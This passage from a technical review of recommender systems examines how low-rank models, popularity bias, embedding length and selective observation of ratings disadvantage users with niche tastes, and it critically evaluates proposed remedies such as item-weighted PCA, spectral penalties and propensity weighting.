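The proofs that a small group's preferences can be lost raise the question of whether users can do anything about it. On TikTok, people have organised to interact with books by marginalised authors so that the algorithm will recommend them more. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people see.

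The theory covers a niche item whose fans like nothing else. A collective of majority users, who don't care for the item, rate it η instead of 0. These extra ratings can strengthen the item's pattern enough to exceed the cut-off, so that the recommender captures the real fans' preference for it. But η has to stay below each majority user's rating of their own favourite, or the system might start recommending the niche item to the majority.

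Suppose ten minority users like one niche item, and 90 majority users like the usual ten popular ones. The minority's singular value is √10, or about 3.2, so a recommender with a cut-off of 4 would discard the minority's pattern. If 45 of the majority rate the niche item 0.9, the second singular value of the table rises to 5.3, and the recommender keeps both patterns and serves both groups correctly. If all 90 rate it 0.9, the second singular value falls to 3.0, because the niche item then resembles an eleventh popular item and a separate pattern for it would do little to improve the model's fit.

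The condition under which Fedorova and colleagues guarantee success is stricter than this. With a collective of c users, it is

cut-off² < min(σ², cη² + s) − η√k × A

where σ is the majority's weakest singular value, s is the sum of the squared ratings from the item's real fans, k is the number of popular items, and A is the largest total rating that the collective gives to any one of them. The last term subtracts for the overlap between the niche item's new ratings and the popular items. When everyone in the collective likes the same ten items, as here, the condition can never hold, even though the tactic can work. It can hold only if the collective's own tastes are spread over many popular items. Even then, the guarantee covers only the fans of the chosen item, and other minority users still receive things they don't like.

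Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and review books. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to recommend books using the histories of 85,238 users. Given up to 25 of a person's earlier interactions with young-adult books, the model had to pick which two of four titles from 2015 the person had shelved. The researchers had chosen the other two at random. On 21,310 other users, the model chose both correct books 66.9 per cent of the time and at least one 98.8 per cent of the time, though guessing would get at least one right five times in six.

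The researchers then picked ten little-known target books and looked at test users who had shelved them. When the wrong answers came from the 100 authors with the most interactions, the model recommended the target in 47 of 149 cases, fewer than the half expected from guessing. To simulate a collective, they took 80 per cent of the training users who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books. For each user, they replaced the less popular of the two correct answers with a target book and added one, three or seven earlier books by target authors to the user's history. After retraining, the model recommended the target in 142 to 145 of the 149 cases. The share of all test users for whom it chose both correct books fell to between 64.0 and 65.1 per cent.

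The effect is large and the drawback modest, but the result is weak evidence about matrix factorisation because a language model has no rank cut-off of this kind. It also doesn't establish that the model learned who likes the target books. The changed training data repeatedly gave those ten titles as the right answer, and every person in the target test had shelved the book, so a model that had only learned to choose those titles whenever they appeared would score just as well. To rule this out, the researchers would need to offer the target books to people who don't want them. They also note that 80 per cent is a very large collective, though they expect smaller ones to work.

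### Popular and unpopular artists

A related result concerns items instead of users. In *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative*, Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad (2023) applied PCA to data from Last.fm, a music service. Their table shows how much each of 1,867 people played each of their favourite artists, with 0 for the rest of the 1,529 artists. They scaled each person's figures to add up to 1 so heavy listeners would not dominate.

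PCA adds the strongest patterns first, so the total squared error falls quickly and then more slowly. The error for a single artist, however, can stay high through hundreds of patterns and then drop suddenly. Halving the error took 78 patterns on average for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For the singer Claudia Leitte, the error fell below 20 per cent only after more than 1,000 patterns.

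A model with vectors of typical length, 20 to 100 numbers, might therefore capture most of the variation for popular artists and little of it for unpopular ones. But these errors measure how well the model reproduces plays already in the table, not how many patterns it would need to predict whether someone would enjoy an artist they have never heard.

Liu and colleagues found a second problem, which they call specialisation, that affects popular artists. PCA calculates a person's score for an artist as a weighted sum of that person's plays of all artists. For a popular artist, the model soon puts nearly all the weight on plays of that artist. It then reproduces the known play counts very well but can't predict which new listeners might like the artist, because everyone who hasn't played the artist gets about the same score.

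Their main theorem shows both problems in an extreme form. It applies to a service where the number of users grows without limit and faster than the number of items. Every rating is 1 or 0. The squared singular values of the popular items grow in proportion to the number of users, while each unpopular item has at most K fans, however large the service becomes. PCA keeps exactly as many patterns as there are popular items. In the limit, it copies every rating of a popular item from the table and predicts 0 for every unpopular one.

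The proof compares the table with a copy in which all the unpopular columns are 0. In the copy, PCA has one pattern for each popular item, so it reproduces all the popular columns exactly. The Davis–Kahan theorem, which bounds how much patterns can shift when a table changes, then limits the difference between the two cases to a constant times mK/n, where m is the number of items and n the number of users. This bound approaches 0 as the service grows.

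The theorem depends heavily on two of these assumptions. The first is that unpopular items keep a fixed number of fans, so their share of the audience shrinks towards zero. If niche audiences grew along with the service, the theorem would no longer apply. In the 100-person table, multiplying both groups by 1,000 would leave the ratio of their singular values at three to one. The second assumption concerns the rank. When there are enough patterns for each popular item to have its own, PCA gains little by combining similar popular items. With fewer patterns, it would have to combine items. The Last.fm results suggest that specialisation also occurs in real data at low ranks, but the theorem doesn't explain why it would.

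Both this theorem and the singular-value gap result assume a complete table. This suits data on plays or clicks, where a system may count every item a person hasn't touched as 0. It suits star ratings less well, because the standard training objective ignores missing cells. If the 100-person table recorded only the 1s, a model that predicted 1 for every person and item would fit the data perfectly. It would miss both groups' patterns, because the data would not contain either group's dislikes.

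### Giving unpopular items more weight

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy, item-weighted PCA. It chooses the patterns that maximise

sum over items of wⱼ (xⱼ · x̂ⱼ)

where xⱼ is the column of actual ratings for item j, x̂ⱼ is the column of predictions, and the weight wⱼ is 1 divided by the length of xⱼ. Unpopular items have short columns, so they receive more weight. If all the weights were 1, the method would be ordinary PCA. A common alternative is to scale every column to the same length before applying PCA, which favours unpopular items more strongly. Item-weighted PCA falls between the two, and Liu and colleagues prove that it can find the exact optimum in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the number of items.

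They also prove that in some tables with separate tastes, ordinary PCA keeps only popular patterns, PCA with equal columns keeps only unpopular ones, and item-weighted PCA keeps half of each. The proof depends on a particular balance between the groups. In the 100-person table, ordinary PCA in effect compares the squared singular values, which are 900 for the majority and 100 for the minority. Item weighting changes these to about 95 and 32, so a rank-one model still discards the minority. The weighted values would be equal if the minority had 30 niche items instead of ten, which is the ratio the theorem assumes.

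Item-weighted PCA improved recommendations overall on real data. Liu and colleagues hid 20 per cent of the interactions and measured how many appeared in each user's top 20 recommendations. With 32 patterns, item-weighted PCA placed 51.7 per cent more hidden interactions in the top 20 than ordinary PCA on Last.fm, and 16 per cent more on MovieLens. With 30 patterns, specialisation fell by 24.3 per cent on Last.fm and 52.1 per cent on MovieLens. Column scaling reduced specialisation further but gave worse recommendations.

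Ordinary PCA is a weak baseline, however. The method performed about as well as weighted matrix factorisation and LightGCN, a neural network for recommendation. The scores on hidden interactions are averages over all users, so they don't show whether people with unusual tastes benefited. The results for unpopular items come from interactions in the model's training data. Computing time may also be an obstacle, because the paper's upper bound grows as the number of items to the power 5.5, so doubling the catalogue could multiply the work by about 45.

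A model can protect the worst-served group directly instead of weighting items. In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) measure each group's loss against the best that a model of the same rank could do for that group alone. They then add λ times the largest such loss to the overall error, so λ here sets the penalty on unfairness, not on vector length. For small λ, the largest loss usually falls by about 2ζλ while the overall error rises by about ζλ², where ζ depends on the data. If ζ is 1 and λ is 0.1, the largest loss falls by about 0.2 and the overall error rises by about 0.01.

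A small penalty normally works by tilting the model's patterns slightly towards the worst-served group, but this helps only if that group's ratings link the directions the model keeps with those it discards. When groups have completely separate tastes, there are no such links. Xu and colleagues prove that ζ is then 0 and a sufficiently small penalty changes nothing.

The 100-person table has no such links. With the penalty applied to its raw ratings, a rank-one model fits only the majority until λ reaches 0.8, then jumps to a compromise. This raises the average squared error per user from 1 to 5 but lowers the minority's from 10 to 5. Two compromises score equally well, with the same squared error. One predicts 0.5 for every item and user, which is useless for recommendation. The other predicts 0.5 for the items a person likes and −0.5 for the rest, which ranks the items correctly.

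### Raising the rank

A second dimension would remove the conflict in the 100-person table, and anyone who tested different ranks on held-out ratings would probably find that it helps. The proofs assume a rank too low to fit both groups, so the approximation has to discard the minority's preferences. Whether a real system has the same problem depends on why its rank is low.

One reason is that random errors also produce patterns, which in a large table can be stronger than a small group's real tastes. Suppose a million people rate 10,000 items, and every rating includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. By standard results on random matrices, the singular values of the errors alone lie between about 270 and 330. The pattern formed by 100 people who all give 1 to the same ten niche items has a singular value of only about 32. Adding dimensions would fit thousands of random patterns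 before it fitted the group's.

In the 100-person table, the same amount of error would produce singular values of at most about 4, well below the minority's value of 10. Tables of clicks or plays may also have much less noise than this calculation assumes, because nearly all of their cells are 0. But a higher rank may add more noise than information if the group is small enough and the service is large enough.

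## Measurements linking popularity, vector length and users with unusual tastes

In the 100-person table, the majority's favourites are also the most popular items, so a model that keeps only the strongest pattern recommends by popularity. Trained recommenders behave similarly. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained three models on three datasets and compared the strongest pattern in each model's predictions with the items' popularity. One model was plain matrix factorisation, and the other two were graph neural networks that also score items with a dot product. The data record only whether a person interacted with an item, and an item's popularity is the number of people who did.

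### Popularity in the strongest pattern

Each pattern consists of one number per user and one per item. Lin and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the strongest pattern's item numbers and the popularity counts. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists are exactly proportional, and it was above 0.98 for every combination of model, dataset and training objective.

A pattern can have a cosine this high without reflecting every item's popularity or containing anything about what the minority likes. In the 100-person table, the popular items have a count of 90 and the niche items a count of 10. The strongest pattern gives every popular item the same number and every niche item 0, yet its cosine similarity with the counts is 0.994 because the largest counts dominate the calculation.

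Lin and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the similarity. They assume a model with enough capacity and a power law of popularity, in which the item in position g has g^(−α) times as many interactions as the most popular one. For α above 2,

cosine similarity ≥ √((2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α))

where ζ(α) is the sum 1 + 1/2^α + 1/3^α + … . The limit is 0.57 at α = 2 and 0.89 at α = 3, and it reaches 0.98 only near α = 5. Real catalogues are far less lopsided than this. At α = 2 the most popular item would account for about 61 per cent of all interactions, whereas by the paper's own figures it accounts for about 0.5 per cent in MovieLens.

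For flatter data, the paper relies on a more general formula and on the largest squared singular value being over 100 times the top item's count. But with the MovieLens figures and α = 1.5, that formula gives a lower limit of about 110 for a cosine, which cannot exceed 1. The data therefore can't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the measured similarities are much better evidence than the proof.

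Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops the power law and derives limits that apply to any distribution of popularity. One of them is

cosine² ≥ σ₁² (μ − σ₂²) / (μ (σ₁² − σ₂²))

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values and μ is the sum of the squared popularity counts divided by the number of users. If μ is no larger than σ₂², the limit is 0. For the 100-person table it gives 0.994, the exact value. Lyubinin concludes that without a pure power law the match with the strongest pattern "need not be strong".

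Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) support the link with a separate measurement in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*. In a model trained on MovieLens, they subtracted the average vector of the least popular items from that of the most popular. An item's position along the resulting direction had a correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. Their explanation is that each interaction pulls an item's vector towards the vector of the user involved. A popular item's many fans average out to something like the typical user, so popular items all move in the same direction, while a niche item's few fans pull it in a direction specific to them.

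The models in both studies have no offset terms. In a model with offsets, the item offsets can absorb popularity, so the strongest dimension can represent taste instead. This doesn't necessarily make the recommendations more varied. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) describes a film recommender with offsets in which the popularity term dominates the score at full weight.

### Short vectors and unfinished training

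On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20 per cent of items account for 86.3 per cent of interactions. When Lin and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model on these data, the same items filled over 99.7 per cent of the places in users' recommendation lists. The most popular 0.6 per cent of items alone filled more than 63 per cent.

Some exaggeration would occur even with a perfect model. If we know only that 60 per cent of people like one film and 40 per cent like another, the best single recommendation for each person is the first film. But Lin and colleagues also identify two causes within the model.

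Shorter vectors hold fewer patterns, so the strongest one has more influence on the ranking. On MovieLens, shortening the vectors increased both the strongest pattern's share of the total squared singular values and the share of popular items in the recommendations.

The second cause is that gradient training learns strong patterns first. In an idealised version of training with very small steps, a pattern's singular value at time t is

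σ(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/σ(0))

where s is its final value and σ(0) its starting value. In the 100-person table, s is 30 for the majority's pattern and 10 for the minority's. If both start at 0.01, then by the time the majority's pattern has reached 99 per cent of its final strength, the minority's has reached only 6 per cent. A developer who stopped training there would have a model with room for both patterns that had learned only one. In the MovieLens experiment, many of the weaker singular values were still growing when training ended, and popular items' share of the recommendations was falling. Training for longer would help, but it takes more computing time and may lead to overfitting.

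The paper also proves that at least a certain share of users must get the single most popular item as their top recommendation. This minimum share rises as the strongest pattern, the one with the largest singular value, increasingly outweighs the others. But with about 6,000 users, as in the MovieLens data, the proof covers a typical user only in the extreme case where all the other singular values add up to less than about 1 per cent of the largest.

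### Penalising the strongest pattern

Lin and colleagues propose to weaken the strongest pattern directly by adding β times the largest squared singular value to the training objective. Computing that value exactly would have taken over 16 hours for each pass through the Douban data, so they estimate it from the match between popularity and the strongest pattern. The estimate takes almost no extra time and was within half a per cent of the true value in their checks.

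They compared the method with plain matrix factorisation and five earlier remedies on seven datasets, using three kinds of test. Some of the NDCG scores were:

| Test | Dataset | Plain model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out data | MovieLens | 0.3572 | 0.3857 |
| Ordinary held-out data | Globo (news) | 0.1709 | 0.1682 |
| All items equally common | MovieLens | 0.1490 | 0.1745 |
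| All items equally common | Globo (news) | 0.0028 | 0.0256 |
| Items shown at random | Yahoo (music) | 0.6672 | 0.6792 |
| Items shown at random | Coat (clothing) | 0.5551 | 0.5871 |

The largest relative gains come from tests in which every item appears equally often, but almost any shift towards unpopular items improves results on these tests. The gains on randomly shown items are smaller but more convincing, because popularity didn't decide what people saw. A moderate penalty improved accuracy on ordinary data, but a large one reduced it. Lin and colleagues point out that popularity can be a sign of quality, so removing its influence altogether would discard useful information.

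In the 100-person table, a two-dimensional model with β = 1 would predict 0.5 for the majority's favourites and 1 for the minority's. A one-dimensional model would still keep only the majority's pattern, at half strength, and everyone's ranking would stay the same. The penalty can rebalance only the patterns that the model has enough dimensions to represent.

Liu, Yin and colleagues correct a trained model by adjusting each user's vector along two directions, one for popularity and one that points towards the items in the user's history that the model scores highest. For matrix factorisation on data from Tmall, a shopping site, the adjustments reduced the average popularity of recommended items by 34 per cent and raised NDCG from 0.0490 to 0.0552. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the second direction. NDCG was 0.0486 without it, compared with 0.0548 without the popularity adjustment.

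### How many rankings a model can produce

Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, had already connected low-dimensional vectors with popularity bias. If each user and item has a single number and there are no offsets, all users with positive numbers get the same ranking of items, and all users with negative numbers get the reverse. If each user and item has two numbers, four items can be ranked in at most 12 of their 24 possible orders.

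In general, a model with n items and vectors of length d can produce at most

n^min(K, 2d)

different lists of K items. The exponent suggests that each added dimension greatly increases the variety of possible lists. But the limit has an effect only if the list is more than twice as long as the vectors. For a list of 50 items and vectors of 64 numbers, which Ohsaka and Togashi used in one experiment, it is n^50, more than the number of lists that exist. They also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't identify which rankings are impossible.

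Another of their theorems shows that if every user's vector ranks certain popular items above certain niche ones, then any other item whose vector lies in a particular cone around the popular items must also outrank the niche ones. The cone widens as the number of popular or niche items grows. If the cone's width is fixed and items are placed at random, the chance that an item lands inside it falls exponentially as vectors get longer. Trained item vectors are not random, so this only suggests why longer vectors might help.

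The experiments are stronger evidence. Ohsaka and Togashi trained matrix factorisation with vectors of 64 to 4,096 numbers on MovieLens 20M and the Million Song Dataset, and with vectors of 8 to 512 numbers on Epinions, a product review site. On all three datasets, the models with the shortest vectors recommended much more popular items. On the song data, one vector length gave both the best accuracy and the least popularity bias. On MovieLens, accuracy levelled off at about 1,024 numbers, but popularity bias was lowest at 512.

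On MovieLens and Epinions, longer vectors allowed wider coverage, meaning that more of the catalogue could appear in at least one user's list. Some pairs of models had almost the same accuracy but very different coverage, so a developer who compares only accuracy might choose the shorter vectors to save memory without noticing that the model no longer recommends much of the catalogue.

This loss can grow when a system learns from its own recommendations. To simulate this, Ohsaka and Togashi gave a model half of each user's recorded interactions and had it recommend 50 new items to each user. They added any recommendations that matched the user's hidden interactions to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. Models with longer vectors recovered more of the hidden interactions, especially across a wider range of items. On MovieLens, models with vectors of 128 and 256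 numbers did worse than one with 64 in the first round, which is all an ordinary test covers, but overtook it in later rounds.

The simulation can reveal only interactions that people really had, so it can't show what would happen if a system recommended items they had never come across.

### Longer vectors as a remedy

Longer vectors don't always improve accuracy. In *Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2025) repeatedly doubled the vector length in four models on ten datasets. On a small MovieLens dataset, the accuracy of the plain dot-product model rose, fell, rose slightly and fell again. On Modcloth, a clothing dataset, all four models kept improving. Most of the accuracy peaks came with vectors of around 512 numbers, well above the typical 20 to 100.

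He and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting and to noisy interactions, such as clicks that don't reflect a person's taste. Longer vectors let a model memorise these interactions more easily. The plain dot-product model was among the most sensitive to noise, while two graph-based models were less affected. When the researchers made the plain model skip the training examples it predicted worst, its accuracy declined less at high vector lengths.

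That fix could harm a minority group. A model that has mainly learned the majority's tastes also makes large errors on the minority's sincere choices, so the fix would skip those along with the noise. The experiments measured accuracy over all users, so they don't show whether this happened.

Regularisation can also cancel the benefit of extra dimensions. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) analyses EASE, a model that learns a weight for every pair of items, so short vectors don't limit it. EASE's penalty multiplies each pattern's strength by σ²/(σ² + λ), and another part of the model weakens the small patterns further. With λ = 100, the penalty alone would leave the majority's pattern in the 100-person table with 90 per cent of its strength and the minority's with 50 per cent. This is why EASE still tends to favour popular items. Anyone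 who lengthens the vectors therefore needs to adjust the penalty too.

Computing resources also limit how long vectors can be. Ohsaka and Togashi note that training time in standard methods grows with the cube of vector length, so doubling the length can make training take up to eight times as long. Faster methods exist, and the researchers used one, but longer vectors also need more memory and slow down each search for recommendations.

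These drawbacks may be acceptable if short vectors obscure a group's preferences. To find out, a developer would have to compare accuracy for that group at different vector lengths, because a small group's gains barely change the overall average.

### From unpopular items to underserved people

None of these measurements compares men with women, or any other demographic groups. A result about unpopular items applies to a demographic group only where the group's tastes differ from the majority's. Suppose a recommender finds 30 per cent of the items that mainstream users would like but only 10 per cent for users with niche tastes. If a fifth of men and a fifth of women have niche tastes, the average is 26 per cent for both. If three fifths of women have niche tastes instead, the women's average falls to 18 per cent.

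In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) studied check-ins at places on Gowalla, business reviews on Yelp and book reviews on Amazon. They classed users as niche if the average popularity of the items in their history was below the median, and as highly active if their number of interactions was above the median. Users who are both, whom they call power-niche users, make up 23 to 26 per cent of people but supply 38 to 45 per cent of interactions.

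To check whether power-niche users were unusually common, the researchers randomly swapped items between users while keeping each user's activity and each item's popularity the same. All three real datasets contained significantly more of these users than the shuffled versions, so niche taste doesn't always mean little data. The less active niche users are about as numerous but supply only 11 to 13 per cent of interactions, so they are closer to a minority group in the sense used here.

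The researchers then trained a graph-based model, LightGCN, on a random fifth of users and measured how much its recommendations for those users improved when they added users from one of the four groups. Adding power-niche users gave the largest overall improvement on all three datasets. For niche users, it gave the largest improvement on Gowalla and Yelp and the second largest on Amazon. Part of the benefit may come from having more data, because the added groups had equal numbers of users but not of interactions. On Gowalla, an average power-niche user has about four times as many interactions as a less active niche user. Active mainstream users are a fairer comparison because they have nearly as many interactions as power-niche users.

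These findings led to PAIR, a method that changes how much each training example counts. It weights each user by their number of interactions to the power a, and each item by its popularity to the power −b. Setting a = 0 gives every user equal influence, while a = 1 gives every interaction equal influence. A larger b gives niche items more weight. The researchers chose a and b by testing accuracy on held-out data. The table shows matrix factorisation's recall, the share of a user's held-out items that appear in their top 20 recommendations.

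| Data and users | Standard (a = 0, b = 0) | PAIR | Item weights only (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, all | 0.0976 | 0.1203 | 0.1203 |
| Gowalla, niche | 0.1201 | 0.1401 | 0.1401 |
| Yelp, all | 0.0276 | 0.0344 | 0.0350 |
| Yelp, niche | 0.0273 | 0.0347 | 0.0356 |
| Amazon, all | 0.0039 | 0.0043 | 0.0040 |
| Amazon, niche | 0.0022 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 |

The standard model gives niche users worse recommendations than average only on Amazon. On Yelp they do about as well as everyone else, and on Gowalla they do better, perhaps because people who visit the same little-known places live near one another and are easy to match. A preference for unpopular items is therefore not enough to predict poor recommendations. It may matter more whether other users share the preference, as members of the minority do with one another in the 100-person table.

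The results for matrix factorisation hardly support the argument by Liu, Weis and colleagues that taking activity into account helps both niche and mainstream users. On Gowalla the best value of a was 0, which makes PAIR identical to item weighting alone. On Yelp item weighting alone scored slightly higher than PAIR. On Amazon the best value of b was 0, and giving every interaction equal weight did as well as PAIR, with a recall of 0.0044 overall and 0.0029 for niche users. PAIR had a clearer advantage with LightGCN on Yelp, where it raised recall from 0.0620 to 0.0641, compared with 0.0630 for item weighting. Averaged over the three datasets, its gain over standard LightGCN was 1.2 per cent.

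## Proofs and randomised ratings on uneven observation

Most of the tests described so far score a model on items that people chose to rate or use. As the programming course example showed, the average error on those ratings can differ greatly from the average error on all ratings.

Suppose 50 people like an item and 50 do not. The system records ratings from 80 per cent of those who like it and 20 per cent of those who don't, so the data contain 40 likes and 10 dislikes. The recorded share of likes is 80 per cent, although the true share is 50 per cent.

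This can make the worse of two models look better. If model A predicts that everyone likes the item, it is wrong about 50 of the 100 people but only about 10 of the 50 on record, so its error rate appears to be 20 per cent instead of 50. Suppose model B is right about everyone who dislikes the item and wrong about 20 of those who like it. Its true error rate is 20 per cent, but it appears to be 32 per cent because about 16 of those 20 people are among the 50 on record.

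Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, produced the same reversal with film ratings. They used matrix factorisation to fill in the missing ratings in a MovieLens dataset of about 940 users and 1,680 films, adjusted the results to a realistic spread of ratings, and treated the completed dataset as the truth. They then revealed about 5 per cent of it, with each 5-star rating 64 times as likely to appear as each 1-star rating. They compared two sets of predictions that were correct except for an equal number of wrong 5-star ratings. The true rating in those cases was 1 in the first set and 4 in the second. The table shows the average absolute error of each set.

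| Mistakes | All ratings | Recorded ratings | Recorded ratings, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 1s predicted as 5 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| True 4s predicted as 5 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The more serious mistakes seem almost harmless when measured on the recorded ratings, because those include hardly any of the 1-star ratings where the mistakes would show up. The last column uses a correction that recovers the true errors.

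### Inverse propensity weighting

The correction divides each recorded error by the propensity of the rating:

estimated average error = (1/N) × Σ (error / propensity)

where N is the number of user-item pairs and the sum runs over recorded ratings. A pair with propensity p contributes its error divided by p with probability p, and nothing otherwise. On average it contributes p × (error / p), which is exactly its error. The estimate is therefore right on average if every propensity is correct and above zero.

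In the example, each like counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each dislike counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 40 likes then stand for 50 people and the 10 dislikes for another 50, which restores the true share of 50 per cent. The error rates of models A and B return to 50 and 20 per cent.

Schnabel and colleagues use the same weights in training, dividing each squared error in the standard objective by its propensity. This also changes how strongly regularisation affects rarely rated items. In the earlier example, ordinary training gave a course an offset of 0.475 with 95 ratings but only 0.25 with 5. Suppose these are two courses that 100 students could rate, with propensities of 0.95 and 0.05. Weighting treats each course as if all 100 students had rated it, so both offsets are about 0.476.

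Weighting matters mainly when a model can't predict every rating well. In the example of 50 likes and 50 dislikes, a model that must give everyone the same prediction would put the chance of a like at 80 per cent without weights and 50 per cent with them. A model that could distinguish the two groups would predict both correctly with or without weights. *Matrix Completion with Model-free Weighting* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about large tables. With enough data and a flexible enough model, unweighted training still approaches the truth, provided that random errors in the ratings don't affect which ones the system records. With limited data or too simple a model, it favours the entries that are more likely to be observed. A model can be too simple because its rank is too low to capture a minority's tastes, as in the proofs above.

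### Instability, wrong propensities and zeros

Weighting cannot add information about people who rarely rate. In the two-course example, the second course has only five ratings, and weighting counts each one 20 times. If one is a point too high by chance, the offset rises by 0.19, compared with 0.1 in ordinary training.

The example of 50 likes and 50 dislikes has the same problem. Across samples, the weighted estimate of how many people like the item has a standard deviation of about 3.5 people, compared with about 14 for the estimate of how many dislike it. If the propensity of those who dislike it were 2 per cent instead of 20, the 50 of them would give one rating on average, and each rating would be counted 50 times. There would be a 36 per cent chance of recording no ratings from them, which would make the weighted estimate of dislikes zero.

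A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. If the system records 40 likes and 14 dislikes, the weights add up to 120, although there are only 100 people. Dividing by 120 gives 42 per cent likes and 58 per cent dislikes, so the shares at least add up to 100 per cent. Schnabel and colleagues note that this variant often varies less but has a small bias.

The analyst also has to obtain the propensities, and wrong values distort the estimate. If the analyst wrongly believes that the people who dislike the item have a propensity of 0.4, their 10 ratings stand for 25 people instead of 50, and the estimated share of likes is 67 per cent, which is still closer to the truth than the unweighted 80 per cent. If the analyst uses 0.1 instead, the 10 ratings stand for 100 people and the estimate falls to 33 per cent.

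Schnabel and colleagues argue that estimated propensities only need to be better than assuming they are all equal. In their MovieLens simulations, weighting never did worse than no weighting, even with very poor estimates. But they made the estimates worse only by using smaller samples. The propensity model always had the correct form, because the chance of seeing a rating depended only on its value.

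Their theory also suggests that overestimating small propensities can help, because the reduction in variance may outweigh the added bias. For a group that rarely rates items, the correction would then be too weak but more stable.

Weighting cannot help where the propensity is zero, because there are no ratings to weight. This would happen if a system never showed minority users the niche items they like. Fedorova and colleagues proved that in this situation a lowest-rank fit may set the missing ratings to zero.

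Wang and colleagues avoid estimating propensities. Their method builds a table with a weight of at least 1 in each recorded cell and 0 in each unrecorded cell. It chooses the weights to make this table as close as possible to a table of ones, measuring the gap by the largest singular value of the difference and limiting the overall size of the weights. Broad patterns of error then have about the same total in the weighted ratings as in the full table. A small group may still lose out, because an under-recorded block of the table has a lower singular value if it covers few users and items.

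They prove an upper limit on the average squared error over all cells. If the lowest propensity falls to a hundredth of its value and the highest stays the same, this limit grows about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for an earlier method. In simulations, the benefit of the balancing weights depended on which ratings were missing. When the system was seven times more likely to record low ratings than high ones, the weights reduced RMSE from 1.026 to 0.925. When it was seven times more likely to record high ratings, as is more typical of real data, RMSE fell only from 0.628 to 0.624.

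### Why a rating is missing

A rating may be missing because of who the person is and what the item is, or because of what the rating would have been. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, complain that researchers use terms such as "selection bias" inconsistently. They define selection bias as the result of people choosing which items to rate. They treat exposure bias, where people never come across an item, as a separate problem that affects data on clicks and purchases. Observation bias, as defined earlier, can come from either.

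Schnabel and colleagues use two methods of estimating propensities. One assumes that the chance of recording a rating depends only on its value:

propensity of an r-star rating = (share of r among recorded ratings × share of all pairs recorded) / share of r among all ratings

The last quantity requires a sample of ratings for randomly chosen items. The other method, logistic regression, predicts whether a rating exists from known features of the user and item. It needs no random sample but assumes that, once those features are known, the rating's value has no further influence on whether the rating exists.

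Either method can fail under observation bias. In the programming example, 250 of the 500 women would rate the course 5 and have a propensity of 0.1, while the other 250 would rate it 2 and have a propensity of 0.4. The table extends this example with 500 men who have the same split of opinion but all have a propensity of 0.4. It shows the average rating for the course under each method, assuming the analyst has ideal estimates of each kind.

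| | True | Recorded | Weighted by rating value | Weighted by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.86 | 2.6 |
| Men | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.85 | 3.5 |
| Everyone | 3.5 | 3.15 | 3.5 | 3.05 |

Weighting by rating value gets the overall average exactly right, but it widens the gap between women and men from 0.9 to 0.99. It gives every 5-star rating the same extra weight, although only the women's were under-recorded, so most of the benefit goes to men. Weighting by gender and course gives women their proper share of the total weight but leaves their average at 2.6, because women who enjoy STEM are still under-represented among the women who rated. Only weights based on each student's type would restore the average of 3.5 for both genders. Yao and Huang's course simulation sets observation probabilities by type, but the types are unknown in a real recommender.

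Statisticians call a hidden influence of this kind a confounder. As *PUID* (2026) explains, hidden confounders make propensities estimated from known features differ from the true ones. One response, sensitivity analysis, assumes a limit on the size of this difference and allows for every case within that limit.

Doubly robust estimation combines propensities with a second model that predicts the error on every pair, recorded or not. It averages these predictions, then corrects the average using the recorded errors, weighting each correction by the inverse of the propensity. With enough data, the result is right if either the predictions or the propensities are right. In the programming example, the second model might infer a student's type from her ratings of other courses. If it couldn't, both the predictions and the propensities would be wrong, and the result would no longer be guaranteed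 to be right.

### Limits on accuracy for a single user and item

Xi, Yu and Chen (2024), in *Entry-Specific Bounds for Low-Rank Matrix Completion under Highly Non-Uniform Sampling*, prove limits on the error for each user-item pair instead of an average over the table. For any pattern of propensities, they show that no method can guarantee an average absolute error below

C × σ × √(r / min(expected ratings by the user, expected ratings of the item))

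where C is a constant, σ is the size of the random errors in ratings and r is the rank of the true table. If a course has hundreds of ratings, this minimum is five times higher for a student who is expected to rate 4 courses than for one expected to rate 100.

The minimum is only a lower limit, so a low value doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. It depends on how many ratings the user has given and the item has received, regardless of the subject or who gave them. The minimum would be low for a woman with many poetry ratings and a programming course with many ratings from men, even if her poetry ratings were no help in predicting whether she would enjoy programming.

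Xi and colleagues also propose a method meant to come close to the minimum. To predict one rating, it uses only the part of the table covering the k most active users and the k most popular items, plus the user and item in question. It chooses the k that maximises k times the lowest relevant propensity, and the limit on the error shrinks as the square root of that product grows. Suppose a table has 100 users and 100 items, and every propensity is 0.3 except for pairs of a less active user and a less popular item, where it is 0.05. Using half the users and items gives 50 × 0.3 = 15, while using the whole table gives 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the method uses half.

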